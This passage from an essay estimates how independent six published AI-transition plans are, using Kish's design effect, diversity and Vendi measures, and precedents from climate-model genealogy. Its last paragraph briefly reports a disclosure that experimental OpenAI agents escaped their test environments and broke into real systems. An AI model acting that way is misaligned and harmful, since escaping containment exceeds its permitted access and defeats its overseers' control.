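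None of these studies measures how close the plans' authors are to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, and the plans come from that world. *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's proposals are essays, and *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* are websites. The MIRI treaty, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Google DeepMind's plan look more like academic papers, but Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints and company reports. Even if a study included all six plans, the plans themselves would add no co-authorship links between rivals, because nobody has signed two rival plans.

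Any link would have to come from the authors' other papers. Roytburg and Miller cite two recent ones. Hendrycks wrote a 2024 paper on safety benchmarks with Adam Khoja and others, and Khoja later helped create *Superintelligence Strategy*. Ryan Greenblatt, who signed Plan A, wrote a 2024 paper on AI control with Buck Shlegeris and two others at Redwood Research. Neither paper has authors from two rival plans. The strongest tie among the six is David Abecassis's alternate branch of *AI 2027*, a piece of fiction that no database of conference papers would record.

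## Estimating the number of independent lineages

The large co-authorship studies don't cover the six plans, so any count of independent plans has to start from ties graded by hand. Statisticians would give this count as an effective number, which is the number of fully independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. The effective number would be 6 if the six plans had nothing in common and 1 if they were all copies of one plan.

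Several formulas convert a table of similarities into an effective number of independent lineages. They measure different things, so the highest result from the same table can be almost twice the lowest. An invented example shows this more clearly than the real plans because nobody can dispute its numbers.

Suppose people from one circle wrote plans A, B, C and D, and people from another wrote E and F. Each pair of plans has a similarity from 0 (no tie) to 1 (identical). It is 0.5 for two plans from the same circle and 0.1 for two from different circles. Of the 15 pairs, seven are within a circle and eight are across circles, so the similarities add up to 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1 = 4.3, and their mean is 0.287.

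### Counting connected groups

The simplest method is to choose a cutoff, link every pair of plans whose tie is above it, and count the groups. If any tie counts, all six plans are connected and the estimate is 1 lineage. If only ties above 0.3 count, the links between the circles disappear and the estimate is 2. With a cutoff of 0.5 or more, no links are left and the estimate is 6.

The count jumps from 1 to 2 to 6 as the cutoff rises, and it can't reflect how strong the ties are. At a cutoff of 0.3, it is 2 whether the plans within each circle have a similarity of 0.5 or 0.99, even though a reader learns much less from near-copies than from loosely related plans.

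Connected groups show only whether a chain of ties above a given strength leads from one plan to another, and so whether an idea could have passed between them through documented ties.

### Kish's formula

The survey statistician Leslie Kish worked on a similar problem with interviews. Interviewing 50 women in one village costs less than interviewing one woman in each of 50 villages, but neighbors tend to give similar answers, so the 50 interviews provide only as much information as a smaller number spread around the country. Maurice Kendall sets out the arithmetic in a foreword to Kish, Groves and Krotki's *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975).

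The same steps work for plans. Suppose each of the six invented plans gives a year in which AI will automate AI research, each is typically off by four years, and the correlation between any two plans' errors equals the similarity between the plans.

Each plan's date is typically off by 4 years, so the variance of its error is 4² = 16. The variance of the sum of all six errors is the six individual variances plus two terms for each of the 15 pairs of plans. Those 30 terms average 0.287 × 16, so the total is 16 × (6 + 30 × 0.287), or about 234. Averaging the six dates divides the sum by 6 and its variance by 36, which leaves about 6.5. The average date is typically off by the square root of that, or about 2.5 years.

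If the plans were independent, the variance of the average would be 16/6, or about 2.7, and the typical error would be 1.6 years. To find how many independent plans would do as well as the six correlated ones, divide 16 by 6.5, which gives 2.5. In general, for n plans whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of the six plans is as reliable as the average of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.287) = 2.5 independent plans.

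Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. In an example from Kish and colleagues, a cluster of 50 people with a correlation of 0.10 has a design effect of 5.9, so the 50 interviews are worth about eight independent ones. With a correlation of 0.01, they are worth about 34. In *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) derived a version that also covers unequal weights. They concluded that it can be read as a conservative value, so it is more likely to understate the effective number than to overstate it.

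Two of the lessons from the fertility surveys apply directly to plans. First, the correlation within a single survey differed between variables by factors of up to 100, and Kendall warned against speaking of one design effect for a whole survey. Likewise, a set of plans has a separate effective number for each question the plans address. Second, Kish and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation itself, because the design effect changes with the size of the cluster. Readers can work out what a seventh plan would add from the average correlation of 0.287, but not from the effective number of 2.5 alone.

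A seventh plan would add little, because Kish's formula approaches 1/ρ as the number of plans grows, and 1/ρ is 3.5 in the example. A hundred plans with the same average correlation would count as only 3.4 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied this problem for sources that each give an estimate, and described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low".

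Giving less weight to the larger circle doesn't help much. The most reliable average would give plans A to D about 14% of the weight each and plans E and F about 22% each, which raises the effective number of independent sources from 2.5 to 2.6. Finding a plan whose errors are unrelated to those of either circle would help more.

### Two plans picked at random

Most indices that ecologists use to measure the diversity of a community treat all species as equally different, so a community of six barnacle species scores as high as one of six dramatically different species. *Measuring diversity*, by Leinster and Cobbold, proposes a family of measures that take similarity into account.

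The diversity of order 2 is 1 divided by the average similarity between two plans drawn at random with replacement. Of the 36 possible draws, six give the same plan twice (similarity 1), 14 give two plans from the same circle (0.5) and 16 give plans from different circles (0.1). The average similarity is (6 + 7 + 1.6) / 36 = 0.406, so the diversity is about 2.5.

Order-2 diversity gives the same answer as Kish's formula whenever every plan has equal weight, because both then reduce to the same division, here 36 by 14.6. Kish's formula is about how reliable an average is, while order-2 diversity is about how alike two randomly chosen plans are, and it makes sense even for plans that contain no numbers to average.

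It also allows unequal weights, which suits readers who have heard far more about one plan than the others. If plan A got half of the press coverage and the other five got a tenth each, that coverage would have a diversity of only 1.9.

The order of the measure determines how much weight unusual plans get. The example gives 2.5 at order 0, where they get the most weight, and 2.2 at the other extreme, where only the most typical plans count. In this example, the choice of order matters much less than the similarities do.

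### Counting separate patterns

Two other measures use the table's eigenvalues. The plans' total variation can be split into unrelated patterns, and each eigenvalue is the amount that one pattern accounts for. Six unrelated plans have six eigenvalues of 1, while six identical plans have one eigenvalue of 6 and five of 0.

The invented plans have eigenvalues of 2.57, 1.43 and four of 0.5, which add up to 6. The largest mostly reflects what plans A to D have in common, and the second largest mostly reflects what E and F have in common. The four small ones reflect differences between plans within the same circle.

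The participation ratio divides the square of the eigenvalues' sum by the sum of their squares. Nobody has to compute the eigenvalues to use it, because the sum of their squares equals the sum of the squares of all 36 entries in the table:

participation ratio = n² / Σr² = 36 / (6 × 1 + 14 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.01) = 36 / 9.66 = 3.7

The result is higher than Kish's because squaring shrinks small similarities proportionally more than large ones. A similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.01, so the weak ties between the circles hardly count.

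The Vendi score comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, who designed it to measure how varied a machine learning dataset is. It uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. First, divide each eigenvalue by 6 to get shares of 0.429, 0.238 and four of 0.083. Next, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign, which gives 1.53. Finally, raise e (about 2.718) to that power:

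Vendi score = exp(−Σ share × ln share) = e^1.53 = 4.6

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes Vendi scores of different orders. The standard score has order 1, and the order 2 score is the participation ratio. The Vendi score of 4.6 is therefore higher than the participation ratio of 3.7 only because it gives more weight to the small patterns, which here are the four small differences within circles.

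Friedman and Dieng prefer this approach to average similarity because it distinguishes ties that overlap from ties that cut across one another. For example, four plans might be split evenly between two employers and evenly between two funders, with a shared employer or funder each adding 0.5 to a pair's similarity. If each employer's plans have the same funder, the four plans are two pairs of duplicates, and every measure gives 2. If all four combinations of employer and funder occur, the Vendi score rises to 2.8 and the participation ratio to 2.7. Kish's formula still gives 2 because the average similarity hasn't changed, so the average of the mixed set is no more reliable even though its plans are more varied.

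The Vendi score also requires a similarity table with no negative eigenvalues, and grades assigned by hand can fail that test. For example, a table fails if plans A and B have a similarity of 0.9, B and C have 0.9, and A and C have 0. Real networks often have this pattern, because one well-connected plan can have strong ties to two others that have none with each other.

| Method | Result for the invented plans | What it measures |
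|---|---|---|
| Connected groups, any tie | 1 | Whether a chain of ties joins all the plans |
| Connected groups, ties above 0.3 | 2 | How many groups remain without the weak ties |
| Kish's formula | 2.5 | How many independent plans would give an equally reliable average |
| Order-2 diversity | 2.5 | How alike two randomly picked plans are |
| Participation ratio | 3.7 | How many separate patterns the plans contain, with large ones dominating |
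| Vendi score | 4.6 | How many separate patterns they contain, with small ones counting for more |

An editor choosing plans for an anthology would want variety and might prefer the Vendi score, but an official deciding how much confidence to draw from agreement among six plans needs Kish's formula.

### Similar careers are not similar errors

Kish's formula requires the correlation between the plans' errors. The calculation above used the plans' similarity as that correlation, but ties are an imperfect proxy for shared errors. The table below shows how the results change if errors correlate less strongly than ties do.

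| How strongly errors correlate | Kish's formula | Participation ratio | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As strongly as ties | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Half as strongly | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Not at all | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Whether ties between plans make them more likely to share errors therefore matters as much as the choice of formula. If ties don't make shared errors any more likely, the formulas agree, and shared employers and reviewers don't affect the plans' value as evidence.

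The true number could also be below 2.5. If all six plans rest on the same mistaken premise, their errors could have an average correlation of 0.6 even though most of their authors have never met. Kish's formula would then give 1.5. An effective number based on ties could therefore be too high or too low.

Errors can also correlate negatively, for example if one group tends to expect events too early and its critics too late. Averaging is then especially useful because the errors partly cancel. If two plans' errors have a correlation of −0.5, Kish's formula gives 4. The participation ratio gives 1.6, the same as for +0.5, because squaring removes the minus sign. This is another reason to use Kish's formula to judge how far to trust an average.

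### How climate scientists measured it

Climate research offers the best precedent, because its computer models share ancestors and scientists can compare their output with the real climate. International assessments rely on a few dozen of these models, which simulate the atmosphere, oceans and land. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, point out that the research groups share literature, ideas, test data and even sections of code. The collection consists of whatever models research centers could contribute, rather than a designed sample, much as the set of transition plans consists of whatever people chose to publish.

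#### Family trees

One approach infers which climate models are related from their output. Masson and Knutti (2011) compared how temperature and rainfall varied across the globe and over time in simulations that held outside influences on the climate constant. They then built a tree by grouping the most similar models first and merging the groups until all the models were connected. According to Abramowitz and colleagues, models that shared components tended to have similar output. A follow-up, *Climate model genealogy*, found that the next generation's models were not independent of the earlier generation or of one another.

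The other approach traces the models' code. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models from published papers, project records and research centers' websites. An affiliation table does something similar for plans. They found that three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in the latest international comparison, up from about half in the previous two. Models with public or widely licensed code had the most descendants, whether or not they were the most accurate.

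Even with written records, the number of families depended on judgment. Kuma and colleagues had 14 families in their draft and 12 main ones in the version they released in January 2023. In the draft, they counted the two largest families separately, although both descend from one ancestor, because the two separated in the 1980s and have each become very diverse. Someone grouping plans faces the same choice over authors who left the same employer many years ago.

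Common ancestry also affected climate models unevenly. The six models descended from one British model gave similar results, and all predicted more warming than average from a given rise in carbon dioxide. Results from the two largest families were spread widely around the average. If plans are like climate models, one shared employer may strongly influence its alumni's forecasts and another may barely influence them, so using a single rate to convert ties into shared errors would be wrong for both.

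Correcting for ancestry can change the overall answer. On average, the latest generation of climate models predicted 0.47°C more eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide than the previous generation. When Kuma and colleagues gave each line of descent equal weight, the gap shrank to 0.06°C. But the same weighting widened the gap between the generations in a related quantity, the extra energy that doubled carbon dioxide traps.

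#### The effective number of climate models

In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) compared the average climate for 1979 to 1999 in each of 24 models with observations, using 35 quantities such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. This gave them a map of each model's errors for every quantity and season. They counted two models as similar if their maps showed errors in the same places and the same direction.

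The maps had much in common. The correlation between each model's winter rainfall errors and the average error of all the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81. Pennell and Reichler therefore subtracted the shared part from each map to see what similarity remained. They then used the participation ratio, the formula that gave 3.7 for the invented plans, and got 7.5 effective models out of 24. A method based on how widely the correlations vary gave about 9.

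These are averages over all 35 quantities. Results for individual quantities ranged from about 3 to about 15, which supports Kendall's warning against using one number for everything. Twelve models already contained about 75% of the information in all 24, and a 25th would have added only 1% to 1.5%, compared with 4.2% if the models had been independent.

With the shared error left in, the participation ratio fell from 7.5 to between 3 and 4. Subtracting the shared error helps to show which models are related, but it also removes the errors that averaging can't cancel. Shared error matters for plans because an official who relies on all six is exposed to mistakes that all six make.

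Kish's formula should only be used on errors that still include the part the models share. Before that part was subtracted, the average correlation between two models' errors was roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, so the formula gives 1.6 to 4.3 effective models. After the subtraction, the average correlation was close to zero, so the formula would give about 24, as if the models were independent. That figure would be meaningless, because subtracting what the models have in common forces the average correlation toward zero.

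Pennell and Reichler also tested how much documented links between models explained their similar errors. After they subtracted the shared error, nine pairs of models had significantly similar errors, and in all nine the models came from the same center or shared code. The documented links therefore correctly identified the most similar models. But removing one model from each of six such pairs raised the effective number by less than 10%. Most of the remaining similarity was spread thinly across models with no obvious connection.

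This suggests that merging *AI 2027* with *AI 2040*, or discounting a plan because its author's former colleague wrote another, would correct for only part of the error that plans share. But climate models are far more tightly specified than essays, and they all have to represent the same physics. The comparison shows that adjusting for ties can miss most of the shared error, but it doesn't show that this happens with transition plans.

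Abramowitz and colleagues also mention that choosing only the best-performing models, without checking whether they are related, can give a worse average than choosing models at random. A reader who keeps only the three most convincing plans may likewise end up with three versions of the same plan.

### Shared mistakes reveal a common source

Two climate models can agree because they share code or because both are right. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree wherever the observations are clear, and that independence only matters where the evidence leaves room for different choices. Likewise, if AI is about to speed up AI research, six groups that looked carefully at the evidence would all have said so in their plans, and their agreement would not show that they had talked to one another.

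Textual critics, who reconstruct old texts from later handwritten copies, solved a version of this problem in the 19th century. They build family trees of manuscripts from shared mistakes. If two copies of a poem have the same strange mistake, they probably descend from a copy in which a scribe first made it. Critics ignore shared correct readings, which show only that both copies go back to the poem.

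Shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. Suppose two forecasters, like the newspapers described earlier, are each wrong one time in ten. Both are right 81% of the time if they work separately and 90% if one copies the other, so copying makes a shared right answer only 1.1 times as likely. Both are wrong 1% of the time if they work separately and 10% if one copies. If only one wrong answer is possible, copying therefore makes a shared mistake 10 times as likely. If five wrong answers are equally likely, copying makes it 50 times as likely that both give the same one.

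The rule has exceptions, which also apply to plans. Some mistakes are so easy to make that different scribes made them independently, such as skipping from one line to another that starts with the same word. Expecting technology to arrive too soon may be that kind of mistake. Some scribes also compared two manuscripts and combined their readings, so their copies belong on two branches at once. Authors who read rivals' drafts combine sources in much the same way.

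Climate scientists already use shared errors in this way. *Common error patterns in the regional atmospheric circulation* (Brands) checks how well climate models reproduce recurring regional weather patterns, then compares their mistakes. Models with similar atmospheric components made similar mistakes, and so did some with nominally different components. The similarity of two models' mistakes was almost unrelated to how good the models were. An accurate model and a poor one can therefore share a lineage, and a transition plan's overall record wouldn't show which other plans it shares a lineage with.

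#### Scoring the plans' forecasts

Readers could do the same with plans by scoring their dated forecasts. They would list every statement that names an observable event and a date, and finalize the list before the dates arrive. Aschenbrenner's expectation that the US government will be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028 qualifies. Google DeepMind's view that powerful AI is plausible by 2030 does not, because "plausible" could fit either outcome. The 2029 treaty in *AI 2040* is a recommendation, so it would not be a forecasting mistake if the treaty didn't happen.

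Once the dates have passed, the scorer would record the size and direction of each miss. If a plan predicted an event for 2027 and it happened in 2030, the prediction was three years early. The scorer would then subtract the typical miss of outside forecasters from the same period, such as researchers who answered a survey, to remove mistakes that nearly everyone made. Any remaining mistakes that only two plans share are evidence of a common source. Kish's formula should use the raw misses, without this subtraction.

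Some of the numbers in these plans could be checked sooner than the predicted dates. Scher and colleagues and Aschenbrenner rely on nearly the same figure for the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, about threefold. If the true figure is close to that, we can't tell from their agreement where either got it. If it is far off, they share a mistake, and the next step would be to check whether both took the number from the same published estimate.

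The main obstacle is that the plans make too few comparable forecasts. If two plans' errors had a correlation of 0.3 across ten shared forecasts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8, which includes both no correlation and a strong one. With 100 shared forecasts, it would run from about 0.1 to 0.5. Scher and colleagues give no date of their own for superintelligence, so they would share hardly any dated forecasts with other plans. Forecasts within a plan also depend on one another. If AI research takes longer to automate than the AI Futures Project expects, most later events in *AI 2027* will also be late, so ten errors may all come from one mistaken estimate.

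A good record on near-term dates might not carry over to the most important questions, either. Pennell and Reichler note that a climate model's skill at reproducing the present climate may have little to do with its skill at predicting change. Similarly, two plans could make the same error about when a new coding system will arrive, yet make unrelated errors about whether a treaty would hold. Researchers can already measure shared errors better in AI models than in the people who build them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures correlated errors on estimation questions with known answers.

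### A range for the six real plans

Kish's formula suits the real plans best. It measures how much extra confidence to take from several plans that agree, which is what an official needs to know, and it requires only an average correlation. The participation ratio and the Vendi score depend on the detailed pattern of correlations, which nobody can estimate for six plans with hardly any track record.

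Of the 15 real pairs graded earlier, one has a strong tie, six have weak ties and eight have no documented tie. The table below converts these grades into error correlations using three sets of assumed values, chosen to cover a reasonable spread.

| Assumption | Strong tie | Weak tie | None found | Average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors hardly follow ties | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 | 5.0 |
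| Errors follow ties, and some ties are undocumented | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 3.5 |
| The whole field also shares some errors | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 2.0 |

A reasonable estimate is therefore that the six plans represent 2 to 5 independent lineages. Six is too many because at least two of the plans shared a contributor, and one is too few because the plans reach such different conclusions from similar evidence.

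Almost all of the range's width comes from the weak ties and the pairs without a documented tie. The correlations across all 15 pairs rise by a total of 5.5 from the first row of the table to the last. The six weak ties account for 2.7 of that, the eight pairs without a documented tie for 2.4, and the one strong tie for 0.4. The best way to narrow the range would therefore be to find out how strongly errors correlate between plans whose authors have weak ties or no documented ties.

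The lower half of the range fits premises the authors could all have picked up from the same public discussion, such as how soon AI will automate AI research. The climate results support this, since shared error cut the effective number by about half. The upper half fits narrower judgments for which the authors used separate expertise, such as whether inspectors could find hidden chips.

The calculation should include only the plans that address the question at hand. Google DeepMind's plan doesn't address a treaty between the United States and China, so for that question five plans and ten pairs remain. The same three assumptions then give effective numbers of 4.1, 3.0 and 1.8, so the five plans count as about two to four independent opinions. Where the plans recommend opposite things, as they do on whether to halt or race, there is no agreement to discount, and an official has to judge the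 arguments on their merits.

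## Whether shared ties mean shared errors

How far to discount the six plans' agreement depends on how often people with professional ties make the same mistakes, and nobody has measured that. The argument for a discount goes like this:

1. The plans' authors have ties to one another.
2. Ties pass on assumptions.
3. Some of those assumptions may be wrong.
4. Agreement among the plans is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

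The records support the claim that ties exist in seven of the 15 pairs of plans. It is much harder to check whether assumptions spread through these ties, because people with ties can agree for other reasons.

### Influence, homophily and common evidence

Suppose two former colleagues both expect AI to automate AI research soon. One may have persuaded the other. Their employer may have hired them both because they already thought so, which is homophily. Or each may have drawn the same conclusion from the same test results, in which case they would agree even if they had never met.

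In 2011 the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed that a record of who knows whom and who does what generally can't separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. In their example, your friend jumps off a bridge and so do you. You might have jumped because your friend inspired you, because you had become friends through a shared taste for danger, or because the bridge was collapsing under both of you.

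Knowing which of two colleagues changed their mind first doesn't show whether one influenced the other. Suppose that people who enjoy technical papers tend to join a certain laboratory and also tend to shorten their forecasts when AI does well on tests. One of them reads the latest results in 2023 and expects AI sooner. A former colleague catches up on the reading in 2025 and does the same. The second person seems to have followed the first, even if they never influenced each other. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to measure how much each of them enjoyed technical papers, which biographies rarely record.

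The economist Charles Manski had described a related difficulty in 1993, the reflection problem. A group's average opinion may influence its members, but it is also made up of their opinions. Suppose outsiders expect automated AI research in 2040 on average, while one laboratory's staff expect it in 2030. Each employee starts with a private lean of *a* years toward an earlier date, then adds a share β of the group's average lean, *m*. The average must satisfy m = a + βm, so

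m = a / (1 − β)

| Share of the group's lean that each person adds (β) | Private lean (a) | Average lean (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 2 years | 10 years |

A survey of the staff would show the same ten-year gap whether they had formed their views alone or mostly picked them up from one another. The spread of opinion inside the laboratory wouldn't distinguish these cases either, because the influence of the average view shifts everyone by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged.

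Some researchers share a past employer because they needed access to its computers. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips, and many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models, according to Transformer. Two people who both worked at OpenAI may therefore have had only that need in common.

Some forecasters seem to have reached similar dates without much contact. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* reports that, around the time *AI 2027* came out, forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold put the most likely date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about the end of 2027 and the median at 2031. FutureSearch's forecast for *AI 2027* was similar, and Lifland's was somewhat earlier. The comparison is loose because the sites' forecasts were for AGI and the scenario's were for superhuman coders. The sites' users can also read the same forums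 as the plans' authors, but most of them presumably never worked with those authors.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) bases its case partly on a survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation, and over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. This makes it unlikely that people worry because they work for an AI company. The survey is weaker evidence about the plans, because someone can fear extinction without expecting it soon or favoring any particular remedy.

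Alexander also says that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. If so, they didn't learn to worry from their companies, but several of them could still have picked up the worry from the same earlier books and conversations.

Contact sometimes changes minds. For *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), the forum writers Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were ready to publish. They report that their positions "converged a lot". They had followed the same procedure in an earlier debate, about making powerful AI obey one person or a few, but had not persuaded each other in this way. So they influenced each other much more on one question than on the other.

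### A shared belief need not be an error

Ties can also pass on assumptions that are true. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sums up two years of progress by saying that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Some authors learned at OpenAI to expect rapid progress, and that expectation has held up well so far, but they aren't necessarily right about what comes next.

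People who share an employer may also share better information. Suppose two insiders' forecasts are each typically off by two years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Outsiders' forecasts are each typically off by four years, and their errors are uncorrelated. The average of the two insiders' forecasts would typically be off by 2 × √0.9, or 1.9 years, compared with 2.8 years for two outsiders. It would take five outsiders to do better than the two insiders. Replacing every well-connected author with an outsider would therefore make the advice an official receives more independent but possibly less accurate.

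Evidence that authors with ties share *mistakes* would justify the discount. The direct way to look for it is to score their dated forecasts, but most of the dates haven't arrived.

### What a second endorsement adds

Rejecting a claim because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. An idea may be true even if Aschenbrenner got it from San Francisco gossip. But its origin does affect how much a reader should learn when someone who heard the same gossip repeats it.

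Suppose a careful analyst endorses 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and a reader starts out thinking a claim is 50% likely to be true. One endorsement raises the reader's estimate to 73%. A second analyst then either copies the first or judges the claim independently.

| Chance that the second analyst copies | Probability after a second endorsement | Probability after a dissent |
|---|---|---|
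| 0 | 88% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 43% |
| 1 | 73% | Cannot happen |

The second endorsement adds less as copying becomes more likely, but the probability that the claim is true is still 73% even if copying is certain. Someone who thinks the claim is *less* likely to be true because the two analysts once worked together commits the genetic fallacy, since their reasons would be just as good if they had never worked together.

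The last column shows that a dissent counts just as much from a close colleague as from a stranger, because anyone who dissents has evidently not copied. The calculation ignores the possibility that real colleagues may also dissent to make a name for themselves. Still, when authors with many ties disagree, an official has no reason to discount either side for being too close to the other.

### The case for dependence

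The sharpest version of this argument concerns Daniel Kokotajlo. A defender of *AI 2027* had pointed out that he left OpenAI over safety. A critic of the scenario replied that leaving shows he disagreed with the company in at least one serious way, but not that he dropped its other assumptions. The critic said he could have quit over safety and still share OpenAI's idea of which safety concerns are legitimate, and that to someone further away, the quarrel looks like one about how to run OpenAI's bureaucracy.

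The critic's first example was that the scenario treats computing power as nearly decisive, although DeepSeek became prominent with less of it than its American rivals. The second was that only an American AI has a chance of being aligned in the scenario, which makes AI safety and beating China the same goal. The third was that humanity survives in the happier ending in large part because the company's managers listen a little more to its safety staff.

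*Thoughts on AI 2027*, which is friendlier to the scenario, supports part of this. Its author, a MIRI staff member speaking only personally, thinks the scenario is wrong to put one American company months ahead of the others and expects China to do much better than it does in the story. Assumptions that both an admirer and an opponent question are good places to look for errors.

It is less clear that the assumptions came from OpenAI. The MIRI treaty also measures danger by the amount of computation used in training, and none of its four authors mentions a job at OpenAI. A focus on computing power seems common across the field. The critic was also writing in 2025, before the AI Futures Project proposed in Plan A to make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Those proposals would hardly serve OpenAI's business interests. The argument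 is therefore stronger as a warning about the group's forecasts than as an explanation of its recommendations.

### The case against dependence

People with close ties in this field disagree constantly, often in public. The MIRI author calls *AI 2027* "really impressive" and puts the most likely date for losing control of Earth in 2028, slightly later than the scenario does. But the author thinks the ending in which humanity slows down depends on "wildly optimistic miracles", and that the ending in which everyone dies is the only realistic one. The two groups had helped each other with drafts but still disagreed widely about what could save people.

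The AI Futures Project and Anthropic are another example. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. The next day, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

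Lifland was more positive about Amodei's proposal for a waiting period, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors. His estimates compare the options:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
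| A required waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland also supports Amodei's calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded outside evaluators. But Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard for an international deal, while Amodei rejects a pause.

Amodei and Lifland really do disagree about remedies, even though their plans share a tie through OpenAI. But both assume that AI will soon do much of the work of AI research, and Lifland's estimates are all of how long a measure would postpone that. If that assumption is badly wrong, Amodei's speed limit and Lifland's estimate of the delay it would cause both address a problem that hasn't arrived.

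The argument over SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") is similar. SURA is the idea that people who think their AI company is endangering the world should quit and say why. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued against it. He still prefers a global pause, but also wants to keep a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safe.

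Zvi Mowshowitz, who had reviewed *AI 2027*, objected in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Irving complained in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, one company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and starts the research again if nobody follows.

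Buterin has counted Alexander among his top five heroes since he was a teenager and says Alexander's ideas about morality became a cornerstone of his own philosophy. In his reply, he opposes Alexander's fallback because he thinks it contradicts those ideas. An analyst who knew only that Alexander had deeply influenced Buterin would probably have expected him to support it.

These disputes may make the field look more divided than it is, because people who agree on the large questions have more time to argue about details. Mowshowitz notes that his practical differences with Alexander are smaller than they first appear.

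### Close on timing, far apart on remedies

Comparing three groups question by question shows where they might share errors. The AI Futures Project says that in Plan A's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. In *The Problem*, which sets out MIRI's view, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

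| Question | AI Futures Project | Amodei | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon? | Superintelligence in 2030, unless governments act | AI may soon be able to build its successors unaided | Perhaps within a year or two, probably within twenty |
| What would make the risk small? | Many years of slowdown, probably under an international deal | The right choices, including speed limits | A halt, because present methods would probably lead to extinction |
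| Pause now? | Yes | No | Yes |

The three groups' answers about timing are close enough that one mistake could make all three wrong, but their answers about remedies differ too much for that. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7 on timing and 0.1 on remedies, Kish's formula would give the equivalent of 1.25 independent sources on timing and 2.5 on remedies. Both correlations are guesses, but the correlation is probably higher for timing than for remedies.

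Disagreement between groups limits how much error they can share, but only loosely. If one group expects an event in 2028 and another expects it in 2031, their errors will differ by three years whenever it happens. But if it happens in 2045, both forecasts will have been at least 14 years too early, and the three-year difference will hardly matter. Similarly, two groups that recommend different treaties could both be wrong to assume that China would sign one.

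Nate Soares also agrees with Anthropic's leaders about the danger but disagrees with them about what to do. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He quotes the leaders' own estimates of the risk against them, and his criticism depends on both sides agreeing that the risk is large.

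### The public dispute of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, ties between AI safety groups became a political issue. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned in a public post that the laboratories were gambling with humanity's survival. The post reached more than 100 million people.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), longtime AGI researcher Ben Goertzel called Coxon's resignation part of a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy". Coxon had written that it was "not a marketing stunt". Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears are heartfelt, but says he held them before he joined either OpenAI or Anthropic. If that is right, it is a clear case of selection, because both companies would have hired someone who was already worried. His time there would then be poor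 evidence that working on frontier models makes people afraid of them.

The broadest charge came in October from the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. Justin Wang's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists in Silicon Valley to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The article focuses on *Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter, which appeared a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into real systems.

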